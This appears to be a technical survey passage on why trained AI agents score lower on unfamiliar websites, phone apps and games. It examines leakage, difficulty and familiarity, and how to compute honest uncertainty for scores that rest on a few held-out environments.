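Trained agents usually score 2 to 13 percentage points lower on unfamiliar websites and phone apps than on familiar ones. Leaked answers from neighbouring steps should not contribute to this drop, because the main datasets don't split a recorded task between training and test. The drop comes from a mixture of unfamiliarity and harder test environments. The evidence points mostly to unfamiliarity for phone apps, but for websites the main cause depends on the model.

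### Three parts of one gap

A score can fall for three reasons when researchers move from a row-level split to an environment-level split. The model no longer trains on samples that contain test answers. It also lacks knowledge that it could legitimately use in a familiar environment, such as where a shop's website puts the search box. Finally, the held-out environments may be harder than the others, in which case even a model trained on them would score lower.

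Four scores are enough to separate these parts. The values in the table are invented.

| Score | Training data | Test data | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_{\text{row}}$ | Random steps from the familiar environments | Other steps from the same trajectories | 74% |
| $S_{\text{traj}}$ | Whole trajectories from the familiar environments | Other trajectories from the same environments | 68% |
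| $S_{\text{mix}}$ | Trajectories from the familiar environments and some from the held-out ones | Other trajectories from the held-out environments | 63% |
| $S_{\text{env}}$ | Trajectories from the familiar environments only | The same test trajectories as for $S_{\text{mix}}$ | 52% |

If all four training sets are the same size, the total gap splits into three differences:

$$S_{\text{row}}-S_{\text{env}}=(S_{\text{row}}-S_{\text{traj}})+(S_{\text{traj}}-S_{\text{mix}})+(S_{\text{mix}}-S_{\text{env}}).$$

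With the invented values, this is $22 = 6 + 5 + 11$. The 6 points come from having other steps of the test trajectories in training. The 5 points reflect a difference in difficulty between the two tests, since each model had trained on the environments in its own test. The last 11 come from having trained on the test environments. A researcher who had only the first and last scores might attribute all 22 points to leakage.

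Purging the row-level split can break the 6 points down further. If the purged score were 69%, 5 points would come from the immediate neighbours and 1 from the rest of the trajectory.

Any of the three parts can be negative. A leak that lowers scores, as in some of the dialogue experiments, could hide a real benefit of familiarity. Some of the 11 points in the last part could come from states that recur in other trajectories rather than from general knowledge of the environment.

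The text-game walkthroughs cannot supply all four scores, because measuring $S_{\text{mix}}$ on whole trajectories would require more than one playthrough of each test game.

### Keeping the test data the same

The idea behind $S_{\text{mix}}$ comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets whose training and test examples differ in source or in the mix of groups they contain. Researchers often compare a model's score on familiar sources with its score on new ones. The two scores come from different test data, so they may differ only because the new sources are harder.

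In one *WILDS* dataset, models must find heads of wheat in photographs. The training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to pick out. To account for this, *WILDS* uses a "mixed-to-test" comparison, which replaces part of the training set with photographs from the test regions and then tests on other photographs from there. Accuracy was 63.3% with the mixed training set and 49.6% with the original one, a gap of 13.7 points that harder photographs cannot explain.

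The comparison may slightly understate how much familiarity helps, because the mixed model has to learn about both regions at once. Training only on the test regions would avoid this, but there is rarely enough data.

When researchers randomly assign many environments to training or testing, differences in difficulty should roughly average out. *WILDS* relies on this for a dataset of Python code from thousands of software repositories, where the model predicts the next piece of a program from the preceding code. Accuracy on the names of methods and classes was 75.4% in familiar repositories and 67.9% in new ones. Of the ten *WILDS* datasets, this is the closest to next-action prediction, but its gap may not be typical because the benchmark includes only datasets with large drops.

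### New tasks, websites and domains

*Mind2Web* (2023) applies graded hold-outs to recorded tasks on 137 real websites. At each step, the model receives the task, the current page and the correct earlier actions, then chooses an element on the page and an operation, such as clicking or typing. A step succeeds only if both choices are right. A row-level split would expose most answers, as it would in the text games.

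The dataset has three test sets, all made up of whole tasks:

- New tasks: 252 tasks on websites that also appear in training.
- New websites: 177 tasks on websites absent from training but in familiar domains, such as travel.
- New domains: 912 tasks from two broad areas, information and services, that the training data leaves out entirely.

Later studies used the same divisions. Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *AdaptAgent*, tested CogAgent, a model that reads screenshots, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Generate a Click?*, trained versions of Qwen3-VL, a newer model that also reads screenshots. The table gives the percentage of successful steps.

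| Model | Year | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on Mind2Web | 2023 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 2023 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4, prompted (50 tasks per set) | 2023 | 36.2 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| CogAgent, trained on Mind2Web | 2024 | 54.4 | 47.1 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 2024 | 56.3 | 49.9 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, trained on Mind2Web and other web data | 2026 | 50.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 |

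The prompted models were not trained on Mind2Web's training set, so the websites in it should be no more familiar to them than the others. Any drop in their scores is therefore a rough measure of how much harder the new websites and domains are. GPT-3.5 scored about the same on all three test sets, while GPT-4 lost 6 points on new websites and 10 on new domains. Flan-T5, which was fine-tuned on the training set, lost 13 and 12. Subtracting the prompted models' drops from Flan-T5's leaves 7 to 12 points attributable to familiarity with the websites and 3 to 14 to familiarity with the domains.

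These ranges are wide because neither prompted model is a reliable baseline. GPT-3.5 often answered that none of the elements offered was right, which kept its score low on every set. GPT-4's results cover only 50 tasks per set. The subtraction also assumes that harder websites lower every model's score by the same number of points.

In the 2024 results, by contrast, GPT-4o lost 6.4 points on new websites without having trained on Mind2Web, and CogAgent, which had trained on it, lost 7.3. Familiarity with the training websites therefore explains less than 1 point of CogAgent's loss. CogAgent also scored slightly higher on new domains than on new tasks. It had trained extensively on screenshots of software before it trained on Mind2Web, so it may have depended less on knowing particular sites. Verma and colleagues also changed the new-task set, because they found that it overlapped with the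 training set.

The 2026 model's score fell 5.9 points on new websites and 2.3 on new domains, much less than the 2023 model's. Its overall scores aren't comparable with the older results, because Gan and colleagues cropped each page to a window that included the right element. Mind2Web supplied only about 7,300 of the 213,000 steps in the model's training data, and the rest came from four other collections, which may include some of the test websites or similar ones. The smaller drops could therefore reflect better generalisation, wider coverage in training or both.

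### What goes wrong on a new website

The results for new websites and new domains are similar. *Mind2Web* attributes this to differences in how sites look and work, which matter more than differences in subject. A model that has learned to book flights on one site can probably apply the same steps on another, but it still has to find the right button.

Part of the 2023 drop occurred before Flan-T5 chose an element, when a smaller model narrowed each page to 50 candidates. The right element was among them for 88.9% of steps in new tasks and 85.3% on new websites. If Flan-T5 had done equally well in both settings whenever the right element was available, this difference would have accounted for about 2 points of its 13-point drop.

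Part of the apparent drop in scores in a new environment comes from how the model chooses its answer, as with the spell name in *Deephome*. Gan and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter model that writes out its actions as text with a combined system, which adds small classifiers that pick the operation, element and option directly and falls back on text when they are unsure. The combined system raised success in choosing from drop-down menus from 14.8% to 39.8% on new websites, but by only 4 points on new tasks. The menu result is based on only 72 steps, but together with better typing it narrowed the overall gap between new tasks and new websites from 5.3 to 3.6 points.

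### Training on a few tasks from the test website

Verma and colleagues came closest to a mixed-to-test comparison on Mind2Web. They trained CogAgent on 292 tasks from familiar websites using meta-learning, which prepares a model to adapt quickly to new data. They then trained it on two tasks from each new website and tested it on the site's other tasks. It succeeded on 55.4% of steps, compared with 44.3% for a model trained normally on the same 292 tasks.

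The 11-point difference reflects both meta-learning and the two extra tasks. On familiar websites, where neither model had extra tasks, the meta-learned model scored 3.1 points higher. If meta-learning helped about as much on new websites, the two tasks added about 8 points, a large gain from very little data. Nobody tested that assumption directly.

Putting a demonstration in GPT-4o's prompt gave a smaller gain. Demonstrating one task from the same website raised its score by 4.0 points on new websites and 4.1 on new tasks. On new domains, the demonstration came from the same domain but usually from a different website, and the score still rose by 3.7 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing GPT-4o what a completed task looks like rather than from knowledge of the site.

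A new kind of task can be very hard even on a familiar website. Gan and colleagues also trained their models on 115 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, and tested them on 174 others. Some test tasks used the same template as a training task, such as "Add a {product} to my wish list". The 8-billion-parameter model completed 33.3% of these tasks but only 6.3% of those with new templates.

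Task difficulty can explain part of this 27-point gap, but unfamiliar websites cannot. The training tasks came from successful expert trajectories, so their templates probably favour tasks that an agent can complete. A familiar template may also let the model repeat almost the same sequence of actions with a different product, even when trajectories are kept whole.

Test set names can also mislead when agents have a memory. The agent in the main experiment of *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) built its memory from tasks in each Mind2Web test set, then attempted tasks in the same set again. The paper warns that the label "cross-website" does not mean the test tasks were absent from the memory. Such a score measures how well an agent uses experience and gives little evidence of how well it handles a website the first time.

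### New phone apps

The clearest evidence that familiarity matters comes from AndroidControl, a collection of recorded tasks on Android phones. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) introduced it with 13,604 training tasks in 769 apps. One test set contains randomly chosen tasks like those in training. The others contain apps, tasks or whole app categories absent from training.

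The table shows the percentage of steps that Google's PaLM 2S got right when given only the overall goal, after training on different amounts of this data.

| Training tasks | Random tasks | New apps | New tasks | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 26.4 | 25.1 |
| 100 | 43.3 | 42.4 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 50.2 |
| 10,000 | 69.6 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 58.9 |
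| 13,604 | 70.8 | 58.5 | 59.6 | 57.4 |

After training on five tasks, the model had learned almost nothing about any particular app, and its scores on the four sets were within 2 points of each other. After training on all 13,604 tasks, the gap was between 11 and 13 points. If the initial difference comes from some sets being harder than others, then about 11 points of the later gap come from what the model learned about familiar apps and tasks.

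A weak model may get only easy steps right, so a difference in difficulty could appear only later. Other results make this less likely. When the model had trained on only 100 tasks and also received an instruction for each step, it scored 3 to 4 points higher on the new apps than on the random tasks. Screens in the new apps also had fewer elements on average, about 185 compared with 222.

Training more weights helped only with tasks like those in training. The experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. With all the training data, a larger set of added weights raised the score on random tasks from 65.5% to 70.8%, but the score on new apps went from 58.7% to 58.5%. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 13,604 tasks helped more, adding 13.2 points on random tasks and 7.4 on new apps.

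Step-by-step instructions also reduced the gap. With these instructions and all the training data, the model scored 83.2% on random tasks and between 76.8% and 78.5% on the other sets. So roughly half of the original gap came from deciding what to do next in an unfamiliar app. The rest remained even when the model was told what to do and only had to carry it out.

All of these test sets keep whole tasks together, so they don't measure leaks between neighbouring steps. They also overlap, despite their names. According to *GUI-JEPA* (2026), every task in the new-category set is also in the new-task set, and these shared tasks make up 87% of the new-task set, so it is unsurprising that the two scores are similar.

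### Recent results on phones

Recent papers often combine AndroidControl's test sets into one score. *GUI-JEPA* notes that this is true of every system whose developers state their split. About 46% of the combined steps come from the random tasks. Combining the sets would have given the 2024 model a single score of about 64% instead of separate scores of about 71% and 58%, and the single score would not measure performance on either familiar or unfamiliar apps alone.

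Current models also depend less on AndroidControl's own training data. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on material from video tutorials. Without any AndroidControl training, it got 80.4% of steps right when given an instruction for each step. The 2024 model trained on the full dataset had a similar score, although the two studies may have graded some steps differently.

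The tutorial training raised the model's overall score by 7.8 points, but by only 5.9 to 6.7 points on the new apps, tasks and categories. The model had not trained on AndroidControl, so familiarity with that dataset's training tasks cannot explain the difference. The test sets must differ in some other way, perhaps in the kinds of action they require. A gap between two test sets can therefore appear even when neither is familiar to the model.

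An official split does not stop test examples from leaking into a system through other models it uses. *Bel* (2026) examined a separate model that judges whether a proposed action is right. Of the 1,393 different goals in *Bel*'s AndroidControl test, 62 appeared word for word in that model's training data. *Bel* therefore made its main comparison with that model on other datasets.

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) used *AndroidWorld*, a benchmark in which agents operate working apps, to test agents on the same tasks in different apps. Eleven agents completed an average of 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in new ones, a drop with a 95% interval of 9.1 to 14.1 points. For example, GPT-5.1 completed a contacts task in the original app but failed to save and favourite the contact in another.

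This design rules out harder tasks as a cause of the 11.4-point drop, but the new apps may be harder to use. *AndroidWorld* is also public, so developers may have used the original apps while building their agents. The drop combines these effects. Separating them would require giving the agents some training in the new apps and then testing them on other tasks in those apps.

*DigiData* (2025) classifies its phone tasks by how new the app is to the model. For familiar apps, it also records whether the training data includes a similar goal. Researchers can therefore measure how much a model gains from knowing an app separately from how much it gains from having trained on nearly the same task.

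### Unseen rooms

ALFWorld, a text version of the household benchmark ALFRED, separates rooms that appear in training from rooms that do not. An agent might have to find an apple, cool it in the fridge and put it on a table. Comparing scores between the two sets of rooms should be informative because the tasks are alike and mainly the layout changes.

Recent work, however, tends to use the unseen rooms to compare training methods. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. On 134 ALFWorld games in unseen rooms, their method scored 2.2 points higher than a closely matched alternative. The comparison is fair because both methods faced the same rooms, but it does not measure how far either agent's score fell outside familiar rooms.

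The same study held out 1,000 shopping instructions in WebShop, a simulated online store, but used the same store for training and testing. Its ALFWorld and WebShop results therefore support different claims, even though both come from held-out tasks.

### Video games

Google DeepMind's SIMA agents play 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. They try to carry out a person's instructions, such as "collect wood". Because an agent acts in a running game, it cannot find its next step in a recorded context.

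*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes an experiment very similar to the one in *WILDS*. For each game, the researchers compared three agents on the same tasks. One had trained only on that game, one on all the training games, and one on all of them except that game. The difference between the last two agents' scores estimates how much training on the game helps, separately from how difficult the game is.

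The agent trained on all the games did 67% better on average than the specialists, so data from other games helped. The agents that had not trained on the test game did worse than the agent trained on all the games, but in some games they matched or beat the specialist. They were good at skills that many games share, such as walking down a hill or picking up an object of a given colour. The specialists did better at actions particular to their game.

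Some of the held-out agents' image-processing components had already trained on pictures from the held-out game. This was not the case for *Goat Simulator 3*, where the held-out agent still performed about as well as the specialist. However, that specialist had relatively little data to learn from, so it was easier to match. The researchers also trained only one copy of each held-out agent, so small differences are somewhat uncertain.

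*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) built the next version of the SIMA agent on Google's Gemini model and tested it on two held-out games. These were *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that first became available in June 2024, and *Minecraft*, with 50 kinds of task. SIMA 2 outscored the first SIMA by more than 10 points in each game. In *Minecraft*, it completed at least one task in 26 of the 50 kinds, while the first SIMA did so in two.

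This shows that the newer agent does better in games absent from its game training. It does not show how much SIMA 2's scores fall because a game is new, since there is no matching version trained on *ASKA* or *Minecraft* in the same way. Comparing its scores in held-out and familiar games would not isolate that effect either, because the tasks differ.

A low score in *ASKA* or *Minecraft* does not necessarily mean that an agent generalises poorly, because the tasks can be hard for people too. On some of the same tasks, people who played games but had never played these two completed about 32% in *ASKA* and 19% in *Minecraft* on their first attempts. SIMA Team caution against comparing people and agents closely, because people more often ran out of time, while the agents explored badly.

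Gemini's general knowledge does not fully explain SIMA 2's ability to act. Without training on gameplay, the version of Gemini underlying the agent completed only 3.2% of automatically scored tasks in the training games, and a larger version completed 7.0%. These figures do not cover the held-out games, but they suggest that skills from the training games carried over to them. General knowledge may still have helped in *Minecraft*, which is widely covered in online text and video.

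In a further experiment, SIMA 2 practised a fixed set of tasks in *ASKA* and trained repeatedly on its own attempts, which Gemini scored. Its average score rose past the threshold for success on the whole set, and on some tasks the agent outperformed the human examples. Lack of experience in *ASKA* was therefore one reason for its earlier failures. The researchers scored the agent on the same tasks it had practised, so the improvement reflects both knowledge of the game and rehearsal of those tasks.

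### Does training in one environment help in another?

The SIMA results show that imitating people in many games helps an agent in a new one. Recent studies of reinforcement learning also report gains across environments, but they differ in what they hold out.

*Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to organise another agent's memory. The model reads notes from earlier attempts, removes repetition and writes a shorter set of general lessons. It learned this by reinforcement learning in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of simple experiments, with a reward based on how well the agent did using the new notes. There, the agent completed 41.1% of tasks, 7 percentage points more than with the best alternative memory system.

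The researchers then used the same memory model in ALFWorld and WebArena without further training. The agent completed 60.2% of tasks in ALFWorld and 52.3% in WebArena, again more than with any of the alternatives. The memory model's ability to organise notes therefore carried over to new environments. The result does not show that an agent trained in one environment can act in another without experience there, because the agent itself did not change and its memory filled up with experience from ALFWorld or WebArena as it worked.

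*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tests a simulator on a kind of environment held out of its training. The simulator is a language model that predicts what an agent would observe after each action. It was trained on seven kinds of environment, none of them based on the agent framework OpenClaw. The researchers then used it to simulate 4,000 OpenClaw environments and trained an agent in them by reinforcement learning. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one OpenClaw test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another.

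OpenClaw was new to the simulator, but the agent had practised in simulated versions of it. The gain is evidence that the simulator was realistic enough to be useful, but it provides little evidence of how the agent would do in a kind of environment it had never practised in.

Training on games may also help robots, although the evidence comes from imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot-control model on 223 hours of people playing 20 video games, then on demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. Its success rate was 90.55%, compared with 85.90% for a model trained only on the robot demonstrations.

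The average covers large differences between tasks. Success improved on 24 of the 40 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on 6. When the robot had to place two mugs on plates, its successes rose from 14 to 30 in 50 attempts. When it had to put soup and tomato sauce in a basket, they fell from 42 to 24. Both models had trained on the robot tasks, so the study does not measure performance in a new environment. The game-trained model also had 12,400 extra rounds of training updates, which Zhou and colleagues note may account for some of the gain. A fairer control would receive the same number of extra updates on other data.

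## How certain is a score that rests on a few held-out games?

A score from nine held-out games is much less certain than you would expect from its 1,626 test samples, because the number of games limits the evidence for a claim about new games. In a game-by-game comparison, Towle and Zhou's best model leads fine-tuned CALM by an average of 12.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 23.8. The model is probably better than CALM on new games, but its advantage could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

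### Why 1,626 steps are fewer than 1,626 tests

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if researchers drew a new test set. For a share $p$ of correct answers among $n$ independent samples, it is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This gives a standard error of 1.2 points for the best model's score of 55.3%, so a 95% interval extends about 2.4 points above and below the score.

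Steps from one game are not independent, because they share rooms, words and puzzles. The persona version of PASA got 309 of the 327 steps in *Deephome* wrong, and its tendency to choose unfamiliar commands probably explains many of those errors. The 309 errors are therefore closer to one independent observation than to 309.

The intraclass correlation, $r$, measures this dependence. It is the share of the variation in correct and incorrect answers that comes from differences between games:

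$$r=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

It is 0 if a model is equally accurate in every game, and 1 if the model gets every step right in some games and every step wrong in the others. With $m$ samples per game, the design effect $D$ is the factor by which dependence increases the variance of the score, and dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

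$$D=1+(m-1)r,\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{D}.$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to test prompts written from shared templates. With 25 prompts per template and $r=0.1$, the design effect is 3.4.

The nine test games average 181 samples each. If we assume $r$ is 0.05, the design effect is about 10, so the 1,626 samples give about as much information as 163 independent ones. The 95% interval for the best model's score then extends 7.6 points in each direction instead of 2.4.

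The assumption is reasonable by comparison with coding tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured $r$ for repositories in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, and found a median of 0.034 across submitted systems. For the text games, a standard variance calculation on the published scores gives about 0.04 for fine-tuned CALM and 0.12 for the intent version of PASA, the best model. At 0.12, the effective sample size is about 70. These figures for the games are rough because nine games are too few to estimate $r$ precisely.

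That calculation needs the number of steps in each game, which *Monte Carlo Planning with Large Language Model for Text-Based Game Agents* (2025) lists for the same nine walkthroughs. The steps total 1,627, one more than in the test set. The games range from 49 to 396 steps, and this imbalance reduces the evidence further. *RealSWE* (2026) measures this kind of imbalance by the effective number of sources, $1/\sum_g w_g^2$, where $w_g$ is the share of samples from source $g$. By this measure, the nine games are equivalent to 5.8 games of equal length. Accounting for the imbalance raises the design effect at $r=0.05$ from 10 to 15 and lowers the effective sample to about 108.

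Longer walkthroughs would barely help, because with $G$ equally long games the effective sample size cannot exceed $G/r$, which is 180 for nine games at $r=0.05$.

### The unit depends on the claim

*When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) shows what happens when the unit of analysis does not match the claim, using classifiers that recognise activities such as sitting or climbing stairs from wearable sensors. The sensor data can support claims about the recorded windows, future recordings of the same people, or new people. For text games, the equivalents are the recorded steps, new playthroughs of the same games, and new games.

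In one simulation, two classifiers were both 80% accurate, so a well-calibrated test at the usual threshold should have found a difference between them in about 5% of datasets. When the claim was about new people, a test that treated every window of data as independent found a difference in 72.4% of datasets. Correcting for dependence between neighbouring windows reduced this only to 66.2%, because people still differed from one another. Comparing the classifiers person by person reduced it to 5.5%.

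On real recordings of 22 people, two classifiers differed in accuracy by 0.07 points. The 95% interval for this difference was −0.36 to 0.50 for the recorded windows and −4.55 to 4.69 for new people, about ten times as wide. Testing on the unit the claim is about, such as people rather than windows, can leave little power to detect small differences. In simulations where one classifier really was 2 points better, the person-by-person test detected the difference in only 14.1% of datasets.

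*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. With text games, the wider set has two levels, games and the steps within them, since a new game also brings new steps.

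### Comparing the models game by game

Both models faced the same nine games, so the simplest analysis takes the difference in recall@1 for each game and treats the nine differences as the data. Subtracting fine-tuned CALM's scores from those of the intent version gives:

| Game | Lead of the intent version, in points |
|---|---|
| *Zork I* | 19.7 |
| *Deephome* | −7.0 |
| *Ludicorp* | 16.5 |
| *Balances* | 36.1 |
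| *Pentari* | 8.2 |
| *Detective* | 9.8 |
| *Library* | 3.9 |
| *Temple* | 30.4 |
| *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground* | −7.1 |

The mean is 12.3 points and the standard deviation is 15.0. The standard error is therefore $15.0/\sqrt{9}=5.0$, and the 95% interval is

$$12.3\pm 2.306\times 5.0,$$

or 0.7 to 23.8 before rounding. The multiplier is 2.306 instead of the usual 1.96 because nine differences give only a rough estimate of their own spread.

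The corresponding p-value is 0.04, so a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the models were equally good on average. Towle and Zhou report a p-value below 0.01 from a t-test for this comparison and four others, but do not state the unit of analysis. The table includes two of those four, and the game-level results are weaker for both.

| Comparison | Mean difference | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
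|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent version and fine-tuned CALM | 12.3 | 5.0 | 0.7 to 23.8 | 0.04 |
| Persona version and fine-tuned CALM | 6.7 | 6.8 | −9.0 to 22.3 | 0.35 |
| Intent version and plain encoder | 6.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 to 12.3 | 0.04 |

The persona result shows that the original test cannot have treated each game as one observation. It probably used steps instead, since treating all 1,626 steps as independent puts the persona version's overall lead of 5.9 points at 3.4 standard errors, with a p-value below 0.001. Testing by step is reasonable for a claim about these nine walkthroughs, although neighbouring steps are still related, but it greatly overstates the evidence about new games.

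The intent version's lead over CALM also depends on which games are included. Without *Balances*, the mean lead falls to 9.3 points and the interval runs from −1.5 to 20.1. Removing any one of five other games instead also makes the interval include zero. A sign test, which counts only how often each model wins, gives a p-value of 0.18 for seven wins out of nine.

A more consistent advantage can be convincing even with few environments. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two setups of a coding agent across 11 repositories from SWE-bench Pro. One solved more tasks in every repository, with an average lead of 13.0 points (interval 8.2 to 19.1).

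### One set of results, several headline scores

The best model's two averages, 55.3% by step and 51.4% by game, answer different questions. The first estimates how often the model is right at a randomly chosen step, and the second estimates its average score in a randomly chosen game:

$$\bar s_{\text{step}}=\frac{\sum_g n_g s_g}{\sum_g n_g},\qquad \bar s_{\text{game}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_g s_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of steps in game $g$ and $s_g$ is the model's score there. The 95% interval for the second average runs from about 37% to 66%. This average is lower mainly because the model did badly in two short games, *Library* and *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground*, which have little influence on the first average.

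The step-weighted average also depends on how researchers collected the data. Ammanabrolu and Riedl built the JerichoWorld test set from the same nine games, but *Ludicorp* supplies 28% of its samples and *Zork I* 11%, compared with 22% and 24% in the walkthroughs. With the same predictions, weighting the walkthrough scores by the JerichoWorld shares would raise the best model's average to 59.0% and its lead over fine-tuned CALM from 13.7 to 16.6 points.

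The same issue arises in *VeriSoftBench* (2026), where four software projects supply 48% of the 500 theorem-proving tasks. The average score is higher when each project counts equally than when each task does, because models solved nearly all the tasks in several small projects.

Weighting games equally is the natural choice for a claim about new games. Shi and colleagues likewise weight people equally for claims about new people. But short games have noisy scores. One step in *Pentari* changes its score by 2 points, yet *Pentari* counts as much as *Zork I*.

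### Clustered standard errors

Researchers can keep the step-weighted average and still allow for dependence within games. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups. For a comparison of two models on the same samples, the formula is

$$SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(d_{g,i}-\bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where $d_{g,i}$ is the difference between the models on sample $i$ of game $g$ and $\bar d$ is the average difference. The inner sum adds up the deviations within each game before squaring them. Deviations in the same direction therefore accumulate, while those in opposite directions cancel.

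On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only about 10%. Miller advises reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now calculates clustered standard errors for language-model tests.

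For the text games, the formula gives a standard error of 5.2 points for the 13.7-point lead. The usual multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval from 3.4 to 24.0 points, which is too narrow with only nine clusters. The larger multiplier gives an interval from 1.6 to 25.8.

### Resampling whole games

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new datasets from the original one. For a claim about new games, each draw should select nine whole games with replacement, so some games appear twice and others not at all. Amini and colleagues likewise resampled their 36 series of meetings instead of the 27,744 individual segments.

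The bootstrap is also less reliable with few clusters. In simulations for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contained the true value 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15. Intervals that used a larger multiplier contained it 93% to 95% of the time. For the nine text games, bootstrapping would give an interval of roughly 3 to 22 points, which is probably too narrow.

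Resampling larger units can make models easier to tell apart. When *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resampled the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified instead of its individual tasks, the group of models tied for first place shrank from 13 to 4. The paper treats this as a stress test because there are so few repositories.

The right unit to resample can also be unclear. The nine games include two set in the world of *Zork*, so they may amount to fewer than nine independent cases. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) checked for similar dependence among 27,000 trials drawn from shared videos by comparing several levels of resampling. Resampling videos captured nearly all the dependence, and larger groups only widened the intervals.

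Resampling cannot add kinds of games that the test set lacks. Hausknecht and colleagues sort Jericho games into three levels of difficulty, and none of the nine test games comes from the hardest level. The intervals are therefore of little use for predicting scores on a game like *Anchorhead*, which has long and inventive puzzles.

### Testing on every game in turn

Leave-one-game-out testing makes better use of a small collection because every game contributes a score. For each of the 28 walkthrough games, a model trains on the other 27 and is tested on the one left out.

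This would have been feasible for Towle and Zhou, whose models each took less than an hour to train on one graphics processor. The ClubFloyd training excluded all the Jericho games, so they could have done it once and repeated only the walkthrough training. If the lead over CALM varied as much across 28 games as it did across nine, its standard error would fall from 5.0 to 2.8 points, and the interval would extend 5.8 points in each direction instead of 11.6.

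The true uncertainty would be somewhat different, because the 28 results are not fully independent. Any two of the models share 26 of their 27 training games, so an unusual training game could affect almost every result. Shi and colleagues likewise do not count their five rounds of training and testing as five independent units. The average also describes 28 slightly different models, each trained on more games than the original. Researchers who adjust their method after seeing all 28 scores no longer have an untouched test set.

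### More games, fewer steps from each

Testing on more games is the most effective remedy. The table shows the effective sample size for different designs, assuming equally long games and $r=0.05$.

| Games | Steps per game | Total steps | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 181 | 1,626 | 163 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 177 |
| 28 | 58 | 1,626 | 422 |
| 54 | 30 | 1,626 | 662 |

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* reports that the standard deviation of a score on 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 7.1 to 9.0 points when the tasks came from only two repositories instead of being chosen at random.

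Smaller environments have their own problems. The first 30 steps of a long game may be mostly exploration, and short games may lack the puzzles that make long ones hard. Fifty generated variations on the same dungeon would also provide less evidence than 50 separately written games, because the variations would share most of their rules and vocabulary.

The number of games needed depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect. With a standard deviation of 15 points between games, they need about 18 games for an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point lead, and about 71 for a 5-point lead. The current benchmark from Cui and colleagues has fewer than 71 Jericho games (54), though their full suite, which includes other kinds of text environment, has 122 trajectories for each random seed.

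Running the suite with five seeds produces 610 trajectories but no new games. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents in simulated workspaces, the correlation between attempts was 0.48. The benchmark therefore averages the attempts at each task, then resamples tasks to calculate its confidence intervals.

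## Is a held-out game really new to the model?

A held-out game is often only partly new to the model. It may share its world, spells or type of puzzle with the training games. A language model may also have learned the game's solution from the web before anyone split the data. The strongest models of late 2026 have learned at least some classic walkthroughs, so *Zork I* is not new to them even when it is held out.

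### Sequels and borrowed spells

The nine test games in JerichoWorld include *Zork I* and *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground*. The training games include *Zork II*, *Zork III* and *Enchanter*, which is set in the same fictional world. These three games supply 14% of the training samples, and the two *Zork* test games supply 17% of the test samples.

Ammanabrolu and Riedl show one situation from *The Undiscovered Underground*. The player carries a brass lantern and a sword, and the sword's description mentions grues, the monsters that kill *Zork* players in the dark. The valid actions include turning the lantern off. *Zork II* also gives the player a brass lantern and a sword at the start, so a model can learn what the lantern is for during training.

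*Balances*, another test game, is a tribute to the *Enchanter* series and borrows some of its spells, including frotz, which makes an object give off light.

It is unclear how much this overlap helps. When Towle and Zhou trained CALM on walkthroughs of other games, its recall rose by 4.5 points overall, but by only 3.0 on *Zork I* and 3.5 on *The Undiscovered Underground*, and it fell by 0.8 on *Balances*. If those walkthroughs included *Zork III* and *Enchanter*, as seems likely, the related games gave CALM no special advantage. A larger model might benefit more from them.

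### New rooms, familiar tasks

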